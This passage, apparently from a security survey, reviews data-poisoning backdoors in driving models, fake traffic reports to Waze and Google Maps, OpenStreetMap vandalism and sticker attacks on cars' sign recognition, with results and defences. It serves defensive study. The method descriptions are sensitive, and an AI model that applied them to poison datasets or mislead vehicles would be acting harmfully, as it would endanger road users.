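Another check is to compare vehicle movements with the map, because a falsified turn may take a vehicle off the road. In Messaoud and colleagues' tests, about 5 per cent of clean cases included off-road movement. With false right turns in the data, this rose to 9 per cent at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, and to about 17 per cent at a rate of 30 per cent. False braking produced no increase, since a car that brakes stays in its lane.

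The team also tried to disrupt the trigger by hiding parts of the training data at random. At 10 per cent poisoning, hiding three-quarters of the surrounding vehicles made the backdoor much weaker and raised the average error on clean data by only about 10 centimetres. At 30 per cent poisoning, the model still learned the backdoor.

*Clustering* groups similar paths so that a reviewer can inspect a few from each group. The team applied it to 9,041 examples and calculated how many a reviewer must inspect for a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one false path. If half the paths in a group are false, for example, seven are enough, because the chance that all seven are genuine is 0.5⁷, which is less than 0.01. Across all groups, the total was under 200 even when only 5 per cent of the examples were poisoned.

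This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a reviewer who picked examples at random would need only 90 for the same chance (0.95⁹⁰ is also just below 0.01). The clustering calculation also uses the number of false paths in each group, which a developer would not know, and assumes that the reviewer recognises a false path on sight. Clustering could still be useful because the clean data contained no braking manoeuvres like the false ones, so a group made up almost entirely of hard stops might look odd even if each stop looked normal. It might also have more of an advantage at poisoning rates well below 5 per cent, where a random sample would have to be much larger, but the team did not test such rates.

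### Reshaped lanes that hide a false path

At the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues presented an attack that an off-road check would not catch. In a real scene, they select the vehicle closest to the automated car. An optimisation procedure slightly changes this vehicle's past path and gives it a harmful future path, such as a turn towards the automated car. The changes to the past path act as the trigger. A simple model of how cars steer keeps the changes physically possible.

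The harmful path would look wrong on the original road, so the attack then bends the lanes in the scene's map until such a path seems to follow them. The altered training scenes show vehicles driving normally on unusual but believable roads, and they do not contain the trigger. Instead, the attack chooses lane shapes that push the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the trigger and the harmful path would. A model trained on these scenes makes the wrong forecast when the trigger appears on an ordinary road.

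The attacker needs a model of their own to calculate the changes, but it does not have to resemble the victim's. The team counted an attack as successful if poisoning raised the forecast error in a triggered scene by more than 1 metre. A lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a car about 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane has about 1 metre of space on each side. At 5 per cent poisoning, the team obtained these results on Argoverse:

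| Victim model | ADE before poisoning | ADE after poisoning, ordinary scenes | ADE after poisoning, triggered scenes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 0.66 m | 0.75 m | 3.67 m | 91.1% |
| TNT | 0.95 m | 1.14 m | 3.61 m | 90.7% |
| LaneGCN | 0.71 m | 1.12 m | 2.92 m | 89.2% |
| MMTransformer | 0.70 m | 1.49 m | 3.05 m | 80.0% |

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues call the attack unnoticeable, which is fair for HiVT. But MMTransformer's error on ordinary scenes more than doubled, and anyone who knew the model's usual performance would look for the cause. The definition of success is also generous, because it counts any additional error of more than a metre, whether or not the model predicted the path the attacker wanted. A predicted position a metre too far along the lane matters less than one a metre to the side.

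When the attacker could use only a random half of the training data to design the attack, its success rate against HiVT fell only slightly, from 91.1 to 86.1 per cent. The attack also became easier to notice, because the share of ordinary scenes in which HiVT's error rose by less than half a metre fell from 95.3 to 83.3 per cent. Limiting access would not help much with Argoverse anyway, because the dataset is public.

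The choice of scenes matters more. The team normally altered the scenes with the greatest influence on training. When it picked scenes at random, the attack's success rate against LaneGCN fell from 89.2 to 70.7 per cent. A contributor who can add only their own recordings has fewer scenes to choose from and might do no better than random selection.

(The paper also reports results for higher poisoning rates and for several attacking vehicles. The success rates for two, three and four vehicles are identical to those for 10, 20 and 50 per cent poisoning on all four models, so one set is probably a copying error.)

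To defend against the attack, the team limited unusually large training updates and added random noise to the updates. This reduced the attack's success by 2.6 percentage points on HiVT and 4.6 on MMTransformer, but made both models slightly worse on ordinary scenes. The team did not try comparing the lanes with an independent map, which might expose the altered roads when a developer knows the scene's location.

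Argoverse has about 206,000 training sequences, so 5 per cent is about 10,300. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey, gives the size of the newer Argoverse 2 as 250,000 scenarios of 11 seconds each. Five per cent of those would be 12,500 scenarios, or 38 hours of driving. One person could record that much in a few weeks, but *Argoverse 2* (2023) describes data from a self-driving fleet, with no route for public uploads. The attacker would also have to supply the map. Someone who republishes the whole dataset could do this, but a volunteer with a dashcam could not. (False reports to a live traffic service are easier to send, but they change a map's current information rather than a trained model.)

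### Models that choose the steering and braking

Some driving models skip the forecast and output steering and speed commands directly, so a backdoor can control the car. Chen and colleagues attacked such models trained with *offline reinforcement learning*. These models learn from a fixed dataset of past drives, which records what the car observed, what it did and a numerical reward for the outcome. The attacker is a malicious labeller with access to the whole dataset.

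The triggers are manoeuvres by two other cars, such as both passing the victim's car at the same time. In the poisoned records, the victim's car responds by suddenly turning left or braking, and a false reward marks this as good driving. Simulated cars that follow simple driving rules produced these manoeuvres, and a program checked that each car was in the right area at the right time.

The team first found that a single passing car was enough to set off the backdoor, which was meant to require two. It therefore added an equal number of decoy drives, in which the other cars moved in a way similar to the trigger and the victim's car behaved correctly. The decoys reduced the failure rate in response to such similar movements from 78 to 100 per cent of drives to at most 13 per cent.

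The poisoning rate was 10 per cent, and the decoys roughly doubled the amount of data the attacker supplied. The tests used the MetaDrive driving simulator, and a drive counted as a failure if the car did not reach its destination. In the main experiment, the target action was a left turn.

| Map | Clean model | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 90–100% |
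| Medium | 23% | 15–34% | 73–100% |
| Hard | 18% | 21–33% | 56–100% |

The ranges cover three different triggers, with 100 drives for each. The results depended on the learning method. On the hard maps, the attack had no visible effect on a model that simply imitated the recorded driving, which failed in 35 per cent of drives without the trigger and 31 per cent with it. The attack did work against the same method on the easy and medium maps.

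Smoothing the recorded paths before training was a partial defence. It cut the failure rate from 100 per cent to between 21 and 31 per cent when the target action was sudden braking, but the rate stayed at 100 per cent when the target action was a left turn. Chen and colleagues suggest that a turn combines steering and speed in a way that smoothing does not disrupt. The other defence, which limited the training updates and added noise to them, left the failure rate at 100 per cent for both actions.

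The simulator gave the model ready-made information about its surroundings instead of raw sensor data, which removes much of the uncertainty of real driving. An ordinary contributor also could not carry out this attack. Someone who uploads video does not control the rewards, which the developer normally calculates, and even the lowest poisoning rate tested was 10 per cent.

### A rider erased from the predicted future

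The video-model attack in *BadDreamer* alters the training clips but not the recorded driving commands. Each clip has four input frames followed by four that the model learns to predict. The attacker inserts an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet into the input frames only. The remaining frames still show the original empty road, so the model learns to predict that such riders disappear.

The team used 28,130 training clips from nuScenes video. They trained the video model on the poisoned data, then froze it and trained a separate planner on clean driving records. They measured how often the video model removed the rider from all four predicted frames, how often the planner kept going when it should have slowed or stopped, and how often both happened in the same clip.

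| Result when the rider is present | Clean data | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model removes the rider | 18.8% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Planner keeps going | 17.5% | 83.8% | 90.3% |
| Both | 12.5% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

The 86.2 per cent end-to-end result applies when the rider is visible in all four observed frames. The rate fell to 64.8 per cent when the test also included clips with the rider in only some of those frames. The backdoor also responded to things the attacker had not chosen. A rider in blue clothes led to both failures in 24.6 per cent of clips, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4 per cent. A developer who tested the model on ordinary cyclists might therefore notice a problem.

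Standard scores would not help detect the poisoning, because on clips without the trigger, the poisoned models had slightly lower displacement errors than the clean one and produced slightly more realistic video. A person watching the poisoned training clips could see a rider vanish between the fourth and fifth frames, but the researchers did not test whether reviewers or tracking software would catch this.

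The team also tested the planner on recorded clips rather than letting it drive. They checked whether the path it produced for each clip continued forward, so the results are not a collision rate. All the tests used one video model, one planner and one kind of trigger.

At the 5 per cent rate, the model saw about 1,700 poisoned clips in each pass through the data, drawn from 2,613 that the team had made with image-editing tools, partly by hand. One determined person could do this, though it is a lot of work, and the attack needs no false labels, rewards or maps. It is therefore the closest of these attacks to what a contributor of video could do, provided that a developer accepts clips from outsiders. At a rate of 2.5 per cent, the attack still succeeded in 70 per cent of cases.

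### Poisoning by vehicles that train a shared model

In *federated learning*, vehicles train a model on their own data and send only the updated parameters to a central server. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and sends the new model back for another round. This saves bandwidth and keeps the recordings private, but the developer never sees the data. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) reports that Toyota and Ford are exploring the method for tasks such as detecting objects and predicting turn signals.

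The team simulated 40 vehicles, four of them malicious, using images from the European Zenseact Open Dataset. The model had to predict the path of the car carrying the camera. In each of 30 rounds, every vehicle had 60 new images and the server chose ten vehicles at random, so zero to four of the ten could be malicious.

To plant a backdoor, the malicious vehicles added a coloured square as a trigger to 30 per cent of their images and bent the end of the recorded path to the right. The altered images made up 3 per cent of those from all 40 vehicles, or about 2,160. Poisoning a larger share of their images made the malicious vehicles' updates easier to recognise, and with a smaller share the model did not learn the trigger.

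The average forecast error was only about 10% higher on images with the square (3.52) than on ordinary images (3.19). The attack changed only the last five of 17 points on each path, which limits how much the average can rise. In a separate demonstration, limited to a single scene, the model's forecast swung to the right when a person stood beside a road with the square on a laptop screen.

Garg and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they tested stopped the backdoor. Multi-Krum, which keeps only the updates most similar to one another, worked best. It reduced the difference between the two kinds of image from 0.33 to 0.06, but the forecasts still turned right when the square appeared. The malicious updates are hard to pick out because 70 per cent of the data used to produce them is unaltered. An attacker also needs to get past the defence only once, because the server then passes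 the backdoor on to every vehicle.

Crude falsification was easier to stop. When the malicious vehicles multiplied the recorded paths by −100, the error rose from 3.1 to 7.9 without a defence, but stayed at about 4 or below with each of the eight defences. A more careful attack, FLStealth, directly alters the model's parameters to make its forecasts as bad as possible while keeping the update close to what an honest vehicle would send. It made the undefended model useless and got past most of the defences that compare updates with one another. Testing each update on the server's own trusted data kept the error at 3.0, because an update designed to cause errors performs badly on that data.

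Vehicles can also exchange models without a central server. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) reports that this makes backdoors harder to plant than when each vehicle learns alone, as long as the attacker can compromise only a few vehicles.

To take part in this kind of training, an attacker would need to control the software in several vehicles, either by owning them or by hacking them. Uploading files to a public dataset would not be enough. Garg and colleagues gave the attacker control of a tenth of the vehicles, which would be 10,000 cars in a fleet of 100,000.

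## False reports to live maps and traffic services

False data can also affect a vehicle without being used to train its model. Phones send their positions to traffic services, drivers report accidents and closed roads, and volunteers edit maps. A vehicle may use the combined data to choose a route, look up the speed limit, or predict where a stop sign will be before its camera sees it. The error lasts only as long as the false entry stays in the service, whereas a poisoned model stays faulty until the developer replaces it. But a false report can take effect within minutes, and no annotator checks it first.

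### Weckert's cart of phones

In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert published a video of a handcart carrying 99 phones through Berlin. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) explains that each phone had its own SIM card and was using Google Maps for navigation. The service treated the phones as a queue of slow cars and changed the street on its map from green to red. Weckert had got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam on a street that was full of people but had almost no cars.

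The false jam disappeared from the map if the cart stopped or a single car drove past at normal speed, so Google had nothing to repair. The company responded with a joke, adding that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some regions but had no method for handcarts yet.

*Google Maps Hacks* (Ahlert, 2020) describes the intended effect as sending cars onto other routes. None of the accounts gives the number of drivers who changed their route, but Android Police (2020) suggests only a handful did, because Weckert avoided rush hour and mostly kept to smaller streets. The stunt took more than a year to plan, since Weckert had to borrow or rent the phones. Others have since repeated it with as few as 20 phones, according to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020).

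### Simulated cars on Waze

An attacker may be able to use software instead of phones. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015), Wang, Wang and colleagues attacked Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, with *Sybil devices*, programs that look to the server like phones in moving cars. To avoid misleading real drivers, they tested on empty roads in the early hours and stopped if another Waze user came near.

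Researchers found that one simulated phone could report a false accident, hazard or road closure to Waze at all of the more than 50 places they tried. Each report stayed on the map for about 30 minutes unless two users in a row marked it as "not there". One slow simulated car could also make Waze show a traffic jam on an empty road. On a highway with a 65 mph limit, the jam appeared when the speed fell below 40 mph.

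On a busier road, the false cars have to outnumber the real ones. By mixing slow and fast simulated cars, the team worked out how Waze combined their speeds:

displayed speed = (v × n₁ + a × n₂) / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ is the number of cars in the larger group, v is that group's speed, n₂ is the number in the smaller group and a is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose six false cars travel at 25 miles an hour and four real ones at 65. The average is 41, just too fast for a jam, but the formula gives 31.4, so Waze shows one. With four false cars and six real ones, the formula gives 58.6. This rule protects the map from a few odd readings, but it favours anyone who controls the majority.

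Simulating cars takes few resources, so an attacker can easily make them the majority on a road. In one test, a single server simulated 1,000 cars traveling at 15 miles an hour along a remote Texas highway. A false traffic jam appeared after five minutes and lasted for the rest of the one-hour test. False jams disappeared 25 to 30 minutes after reports stopped, or within two to five minutes once the reported speeds returned to normal.

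Waze diverted drivers only if it estimated that the detour would be faster than the jammed road. False accidents and roadworks appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later, without verification, but false jams did not.

The team informed Google. An April 2016 update greatly reduced the location data the app sent. This made it harder to track other users, a privacy problem the team had also found, but the update did not solve the problem of simulated devices. The tests are a decade old, so they do not show how easily Waze could be fooled today.

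### Telling real devices from simulated ones

A server cannot rely on the GPS position a device reports, because the sender can fake it. Wang and colleagues proposed checking whether devices have ever been physically close to each other. The server has one phone broadcast a random code as the name of a Wi-Fi network, and a second phone proves that it is nearby by sending the code back to the server. With the phones in two cars travelling at about 65 miles an hour, this worked 98 per cent of the time at distances under 80 metres and less than 10 per cent beyond 140 metres.

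Each successful check links two devices, and over time the links form a network. Real drivers come near many other real drivers, so they can form links with many of them. Simulated cars can link to one another as often as the attacker likes, but they can link to real drivers only through a physical phone that the attacker carries around. The simulated cars therefore form a cluster with few links to real drivers.

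An existing algorithm called SybilRank can find this cluster. It starts from a few trusted points, such as public Wi-Fi stations at known addresses, and calculates where short random walks along the links are likely to end:

trust score = probability that a walk ends at the device / number of links the device has.

The team also gave more weight to links between devices that had met repeatedly. Few walks cross into the false cluster, so the devices in it get low scores. Dividing each device's score by its number of links prevents it from gaining trust just by having many links.

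The team simulated 10,000 real users and 1,000 false devices, and measured how often the algorithm gave a random false device a lower score than a random real one. When the attacker used one physical phone, the algorithm did so more than 98 per cent of the time, even after that phone had made 50,000 links to real users. The attacker needed at least 500 physical phones to reduce this rate to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Small groups of false devices were harder to detect, and the rate fell to 90 per cent for a group of 20. The team generated the links from general patterns of how people meet, so the figures could differ in a real city.

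This defence would probably not have stopped Weckert, whose phones were real and could have exchanged codes with passing cars. A service could look for phones that stay unusually close together, but the phones of passengers on a bus do this too. Counting such a group as one vehicle would be safer than discarding its data. Wang and colleagues point out that discarding all contradictory reports would also be risky, because an attacker could then disable the service by flooding it with them.

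### Vandalism of OpenStreetMap

False traffic reports expire, but a false map edit remains until somebody corrects it. OpenStreetMap publishes edits immediately and relies on volunteers to find false ones.

In January 2012, OpenStreetMap volunteers noticed two accounts on Google's network in India that were damaging the map. Maron, Slater and Coast (2012) report in *Google IP Vandalizing OpenStreetMap* that the edits included reversed and deleted one-way streets in London and New York, as well as a fake Olympic stadium. The most obvious vandalism began around a Thursday. OpenStreetMap blocked one of the accounts for a day on the Friday, but its owner resumed on the Monday. The post gives no information on how long the wrong street directions stayed on the map.

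UPI (2012) reported that Google attributed the edits to two contractors who had acted on their own behalf and no longer worked on its projects. Tom Hughes, the administrator who discovered the edits, thought OpenStreetMap was exaggerating. He said in The Register's *Google accused of vandalising OpenStreetMap* (2012) that there was no evidence they differed from the bogus edits the project received all the time.

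A 2018 case shows that correcting the original map may not be enough. On 10 August, a user replaced New York City's name on OpenStreetMap with an antisemitic slur. OpenStreetMap's *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018) states that volunteers fixed the map within two hours and blocked the user. By then the edit had entered the review queue at Mapbox, a company that supplies maps to other businesses. Mapbox flagged the edit on 16 August, but a human reviewer approved it by mistake, according to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018).

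The slur appeared on 30 August in the maps of Snapchat, Foursquare and the bicycle-hire service Citi Bike, 20 days after the original edit. It stayed online for four hours. Gundersen's *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, Mapbox's account of the incident, says the company removed it 57 minutes after a customer reported it. Mapbox then suspended its review system and promised to have more than one person check such changes. It was reviewing about 70,000 map changes a day at the time and blocking around 50 cases of vandalism. Villarreal's *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name* (2018) reports that the same user had attempted more than 80 changes and that Mapbox blocked all but this one.

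Most known vandalism does not last long. Juhász, Hochmair and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Effects of Pokémon Go Vandalism on OpenStreetMap*, studied players who added false paths and lakes to the map to gain an advantage in the game. Volunteers corrected half of these edits within 8.5 hours and two-thirds within a day, but the average was about 19 days because some edits lasted much longer, one of them for about two years. The study could include only vandalism that someone had noticed, so the real average is probably higher.

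The vandals' accounts had a median age of 35 minutes, compared with 4.8 years for the volunteers who corrected the damage, so an account's history is useful for automatic detection. *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* (Tempelmeier and Demidova, 2022) presents a neural network that examines a user's history, the type and number of edits, and details such as the editing software. In the main test, it found 83 per cent of the vandalism, and 80 per cent of its alarms were correct. On a second dataset, both figures were about 70 per cent. Without the account history, the share of correct alarms fell to 67 per cent in the main test and 54 per cent on the second dataset. An attacker could avoid suspicion by maintaining a normal-looking account for a long time, though this takes effort.

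Half the examples in these tests were vandalism, a far higher share than in practice. *Cartographic Vandalism in the Era of Location-Based Games* (2020) cites an estimate that 0.2 per cent of edits are vandalism. If the same were true of the batches of edits that the network examines, 100,000 batches would include 200 cases. The network would detect 166 of them but also flag about 20,000 harmless batches. With the strictest setting the paper describes, it would detect only 40 and flag about 600 harmless batches.

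OpenStreetMap also limits how fast people can edit. *What happens when VGI is threatened?* (2025), on volunteered geographic information (VGI), traces this limit to vandalism that Israeli volunteers reported in October 2023. CTech reports that in one attack, a newly registered user deleted most of Tel Aviv from the map. GIScience Heidelberg's *A new rate limit is introduced* estimates that a limit of 1,000 edits an hour would affect about 2.5 per cent of new users. It would have affected 294 of the users that OpenStreetMap had blocked, but not about 601 others.

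The limit reduces mass deletion but cannot stop someone from removing a single stop sign. A participant in the forum discussion *Cyber attacks in the OSM space* attributes past attacks to nationalism and personal grudges rather than any plan to misuse the map. No account of these incidents describes an automated vehicle acting on the false data.

### When the map and the camera disagree

An attacker might delete a real stop sign from the map or add one where none exists. If the car's camera correctly detects whether a sign is there, the car's response depends on whether its software gives priority to the map or the camera.

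| The car trusts | Real sign deleted from the map | Invented sign added to the map |
|---|---|---|
| The camera | It stops | It drives on |
| The map | It runs the stop sign | It stops for no reason |
| The more cautious of the two | It stops | It stops for no reason |

A car that trusts only its camera is safe from false map entries, but the map cannot help it when a branch hides the sign or a backdoor makes the perception model misread it. The cautious car misses a sign only if both sources fail. If the camera misses 1 per cent of stop signs and the map lacks 2 per cent, the car misses

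0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 0.02 per cent,

provided that the errors are independent. They may not be, since an attacker could delete a sign from the map and put a sticker on the same sign. Some map editors also work from street photographs in which software has detected the signs, so a fault in similar software could affect both the map and the car.

If a car stops whenever either its map or its sensors indicate a stop sign, unnecessary stops become more common, because an error in either can cause one. An attacker could make the car stop on a fast road with a single map edit, and a driver behind might not expect it. Similarly, a car that obeys the lower of two speed limits ignores a false increase on the map, but would slow down if somebody changed a motorway's limit to 20 miles an hour.

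A system could also treat the map as a prior expectation and let the camera raise or lower it. Bayes' rule gives

odds after the camera's report = odds from the map × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio compares how often the camera would give that report with and without a real sign. Suppose the camera reports a sign in 95 per cent of cases where one exists and 2 per cent where none does, a ratio of 47.5. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the system assumes only a 0.1 per cent chance of a sign where the map shows none, a correct camera report raises that chance to just 4.5 per cent. The car could then ignore a real stop sign because somebody had deleted it from the map.

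A second report would raise the chance to 69 per cent if its errors were independent of the first, but consecutive pictures often contain the same error. If the car started from a 10 per cent chance instead, one report would raise it to 84 per cent. The car would be less vulnerable to deleted signs, but it would also stop more often when the camera reported a sign that did not exist.

An invented sign has the opposite effect. If the system assigns a 99 per cent probability to a sign being there because the map shows one, and the camera detects no sign, that probability falls only to 83 per cent.

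A one-way street reversed in the map data causes a problem earlier in the journey, because the car plans its route before its camera can see the junction. The car could still avoid the wrong turn if its camera recognises the no-entry sign and the system lets that detection override the route.

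## When a misread sign or a wrong forecast becomes a dangerous manoeuvre

A model's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong. A wrong output causes a crash only if the error lasts until the car can no longer react, nothing else corrects it, and somebody is in the way:

A misread sign or a wrong forecast leads to a crash if the error lasts too long, nothing corrects it, and somebody is in the way. The probability of a crash is the product of the probabilities of these three conditions, with the second and third each calculated on the assumption that the conditions before it have been met.

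Most experiments measure errors on single images, so they do not give any of these three probabilities. Researchers have tested altered physical signs on real cars far more often than poisoned datasets, so much of the evidence comes from evasion attacks.

### Stickers on a real stop sign

In an early test, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers resembling street art on an American stop sign. They had computed the pattern for their own classifier, which covered 17 kinds of sign and classified 91 per cent of its test images correctly. They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed-limit sign in every picture, though often by a small margin. In one, it gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37 per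 cent and "stop" 31 per cent.

The team then filmed the sign with a phone mounted on a car travelling at up to 20 mph, cropped every tenth frame to the sign by hand and classified it. The attack succeeded in 84.8 per cent of these frames. When software cropped the images less precisely, the success rate averaged 70 per cent. The car did not respond to the classifications, and Eykholt and colleagues expected a real car to take a vote over several frames before acting.

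### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models to find out whether such attacks work on cars in general. Their study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, was led by the University of California, Irvine, and appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They did not name the four cars, but chose them from a published list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

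One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, giving five functions to attack. The team tried to hide signs from each function with three published sticker attacks, each computed on two research models, for 30 combinations in total. They drove past each sign three times.

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67 per cent) worked. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent for stickers tested on models other than the one used to design them. Both successful attacks were on the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both kinds of sign, and they worked in all three runs. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car.

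The team ran the tests at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. They judged success by whether the sign appeared on the car's display, so the results do not show whether a car would have braked. Map data cannot have caused the failed attacks, because no map contained the temporary signs. The team also found no evidence that the tested brands combine the camera with other sources to read signs.

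UC Irvine (2025) announced that stickers could also make some cars detect signs that do not exist, but its tests on commercial cars covered only hidden signs. A later 2025 study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested false signs, using an image generator to design posters that software detects as signs. Two commercial cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" warning in 97 per cent of runs. Only 21 per cent of people shown the generated images thought they contained a real sign.

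### How remembering a sign changes the result

One reason for the difference between hidden and false signs is that many cars store the signs they detect. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software typically discards an object within three seconds.

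A sticker therefore has to hide the sign during the whole approach, while a false sign has to work only once. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If the attack succeeds in stretch i with probability pᵢ, and the stretches are independent, then

P(real sign stays hidden) = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₘ,

P(false sign is accepted) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ... × (1 − pₘ).

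If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of success in each of five stretches, the car misses the real sign in 3 per cent of approaches but accepts the false one in 97 per cent. The team applied the first formula to the three sticker attacks, using research models that the attackers could fully inspect. The average success rates per frame were 87.1, 56.8 and 47.5 per cent, but with memory the estimated rates fell to 45.1, 6.6 and 5.2 per cent.

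The one car on which the attacks worked was among the three that remembered signs, so memory did not prevent them. An approach from 50 metres at 5 mph takes about 22 seconds, and one second of clear detection would have been enough for the car to memorise the sign, so the stickers must have hidden the sign almost continuously. All 30 combinations also gave the same result in each of their three runs. With so few runs this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a car's errors on a given sign are strongly correlated.

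### Running the stop sign in a simulator

In a *closed-loop* test, the car acts on its model's output, and each action changes what the car observes next. Wang, Luo and colleagues ran such a test with signs that had stickers on them. They gave a simulated car the detection rates they had measured in filmed footage at different distances from each sign.

None of the five attacks made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten runs at each speed. The most effective attack had hidden the sign from the detector in 71.2 per cent of frames, but mostly at distances where the detector rarely or never found even an unaltered sign. Another sticker worked best from far away, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector found the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames, early enough for a car at 30 mph to stop.

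The team then redesigned the stickers to work between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the last point at which the car can brake. Against the YOLOv5 detector, this raised the success rate per frame from 41.0 to 62.3 per cent. The same redesigned sticker never made the car run the sign at 25 mph, but did so in 80 per cent of trials at 30 mph and in every trial at 35 mph. A faster car has to start braking farther away, where the sign looks smaller and this sticker worked better, so a single error rate could not have predicted all three results.

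The simulator dropped detections at random within each distance range, which makes it easier for the tracker to recover than if the detector had missed the sign many times in a row. Even so, at 35 mph the redesigned sticker succeeded in at least 90 per cent of runs with every tracker setting the team tried, including one that kept a sign in memory for 40 missed frames.

A car can also recognise the sign too late. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues, 2025), a simulated car travelling at 85 km/h stopped about 4 metres before a plain stop sign and about 10 metres beyond an altered one. An experiment that counted only whether the detector eventually found the sign would have missed this failure.

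Range also matters for false signs. The 2025 poster study tested false stop signs in a closed-loop simulation. Its own design made the car stop in all ten runs. Three older designs never did, because the car detected them too late for them to affect its driving.

### Twenty frames before the car must brake

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. If it brakes at 3 m/s², a moderate rate, its stopping distance is

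v² / 2a = 13.9² / (2 × 3) ≈ 32 metres.

If the model can recognise the sign from 60 metres away, the car has 28 metres, or about two seconds, before it must start braking. At ten frames a second, the model has 20 chances to read the sign.

Suppose it misreads each frame with a probability of 0.848, the rate Eykholt and colleagues measured from their moving car, and reads the others correctly. If the errors are independent, the probability that it misreads all 20 is

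0.848²⁰ ≈ 0.037, or about 4 per cent.

If the errors are fully correlated across frames, the model misreads either every frame or none, and the probability that it misreads every frame is 84.8 per cent. The same error rate can therefore mean that the car misses one sign in 27, or more than four in five.

The 4 per cent figure assumes that one correct frame is enough. Many systems are stricter, because a car that acted on every detection would often brake unnecessarily. One of the tracker settings in the simulations, taken from Baidu's Apollo driving software, requires four detections in a row.

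| Rule for accepting the stop sign | Sign missed, independent errors | Sign missed, fully correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| One correct frame out of 20 | 3.7% | 84.8% |
| Four correct frames in a row | 99.2% | 84.8% |
| More than half of the 20 frames | Over 99.9% | 84.8% |

Requiring several detections before the car acts on a sign filters out occasional errors, but if most frames are misread, it filters out the occasional correct reading. Having independent errors across frames therefore protects the car only if it acts on rare correct readings or if the error rate is much lower than that.

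A backdoor tends to make errors correlated across frames. Motion blur and passing shadows change between frames, so the errors they cause are independent, but a trigger stays on the sign throughout the approach. The poisoned training images usually show the trigger at many sizes and angles, always with the same false label, so the model learns to give the same wrong answer from many viewpoints.

Backdoors can have very high error rates as well. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes a backdoored sign detector based on the BadNets experiments, with a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector classified 85 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and the attack success rate was 99.2 per cent, defined as

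1 − (accuracy with the trigger / accuracy without it).

It classified only about 0.7 per cent of the triggered images correctly. At that rate, it would misread all 20 frames in about 87 per cent of approaches, even if the errors were independent. However, the 0.7 per cent figure comes from separate test images, not from a car approaching a sign.

Distance could weaken a backdoor with a small trigger. An American stop sign is about 76 centimetres wide and a Post-it note about 7.6, so when the sign is 30 pixels wide in the camera image, the note is only three pixels wide. The model may read the sign correctly from far away, then start to misread it as the note becomes visible. A car that keeps its first reading would still stop, but one that uses its latest reading might not. Wang, Xie and colleagues raised the same question about stickers that make one sign look like another, but did not test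 which reading commercial cars use.

### What other sensors, drivers and traffic can catch

If the camera misreads a stop sign, a map can still show that it is there, provided that the map entry is correct and the software gives it enough weight. A map is less useful for checking forecasts, because it cannot reveal a false forecast that keeps another car in its lane.

Lidar and radar offer little protection against a misread sign, but a second camera can help. Romano Martinez and colleagues added a side camera that triggered full braking when it detected the altered sign, and the simulated car stopped 3 metres before the sign. This would probably work against a backdoor only if the second camera used a model trained on different data, because two cameras that share a poisoned model can make the same mistake.

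The other sensors are more useful once the car has missed the sign, because they can detect a vehicle on the crossing road. At 50 km/h, an emergency stop at 8 m/s² takes about 12 metres, plus the distance the car covers before the brakes respond. Braking may prevent a collision at an open junction, but it may come too late where a building or hedge hides the crossing road.

If the perception model misses a person instead of a sign, the error can lead directly to a crash. Wang, Luo and colleagues also simulated pedestrians wearing a T-shirt with a pattern designed to hide them from the camera. The original pattern led to collisions in an average of 47 per cent of runs, and a version redesigned for the relevant distances led to collisions in 82 per cent. Lidar might have prevented some of these collisions, because a printed pattern does not change a person's shape. But combining sensors is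 not a complete defence. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that creates false lidar objects consistent with the camera image, so software comparing the two accepts them.

Sensors can reveal a forecasting error only after the other vehicle has started to move differently from the forecast. The system keeps updating its forecasts, so a brief error may do no harm, but within a second a car can brake sharply or miss its chance to brake.

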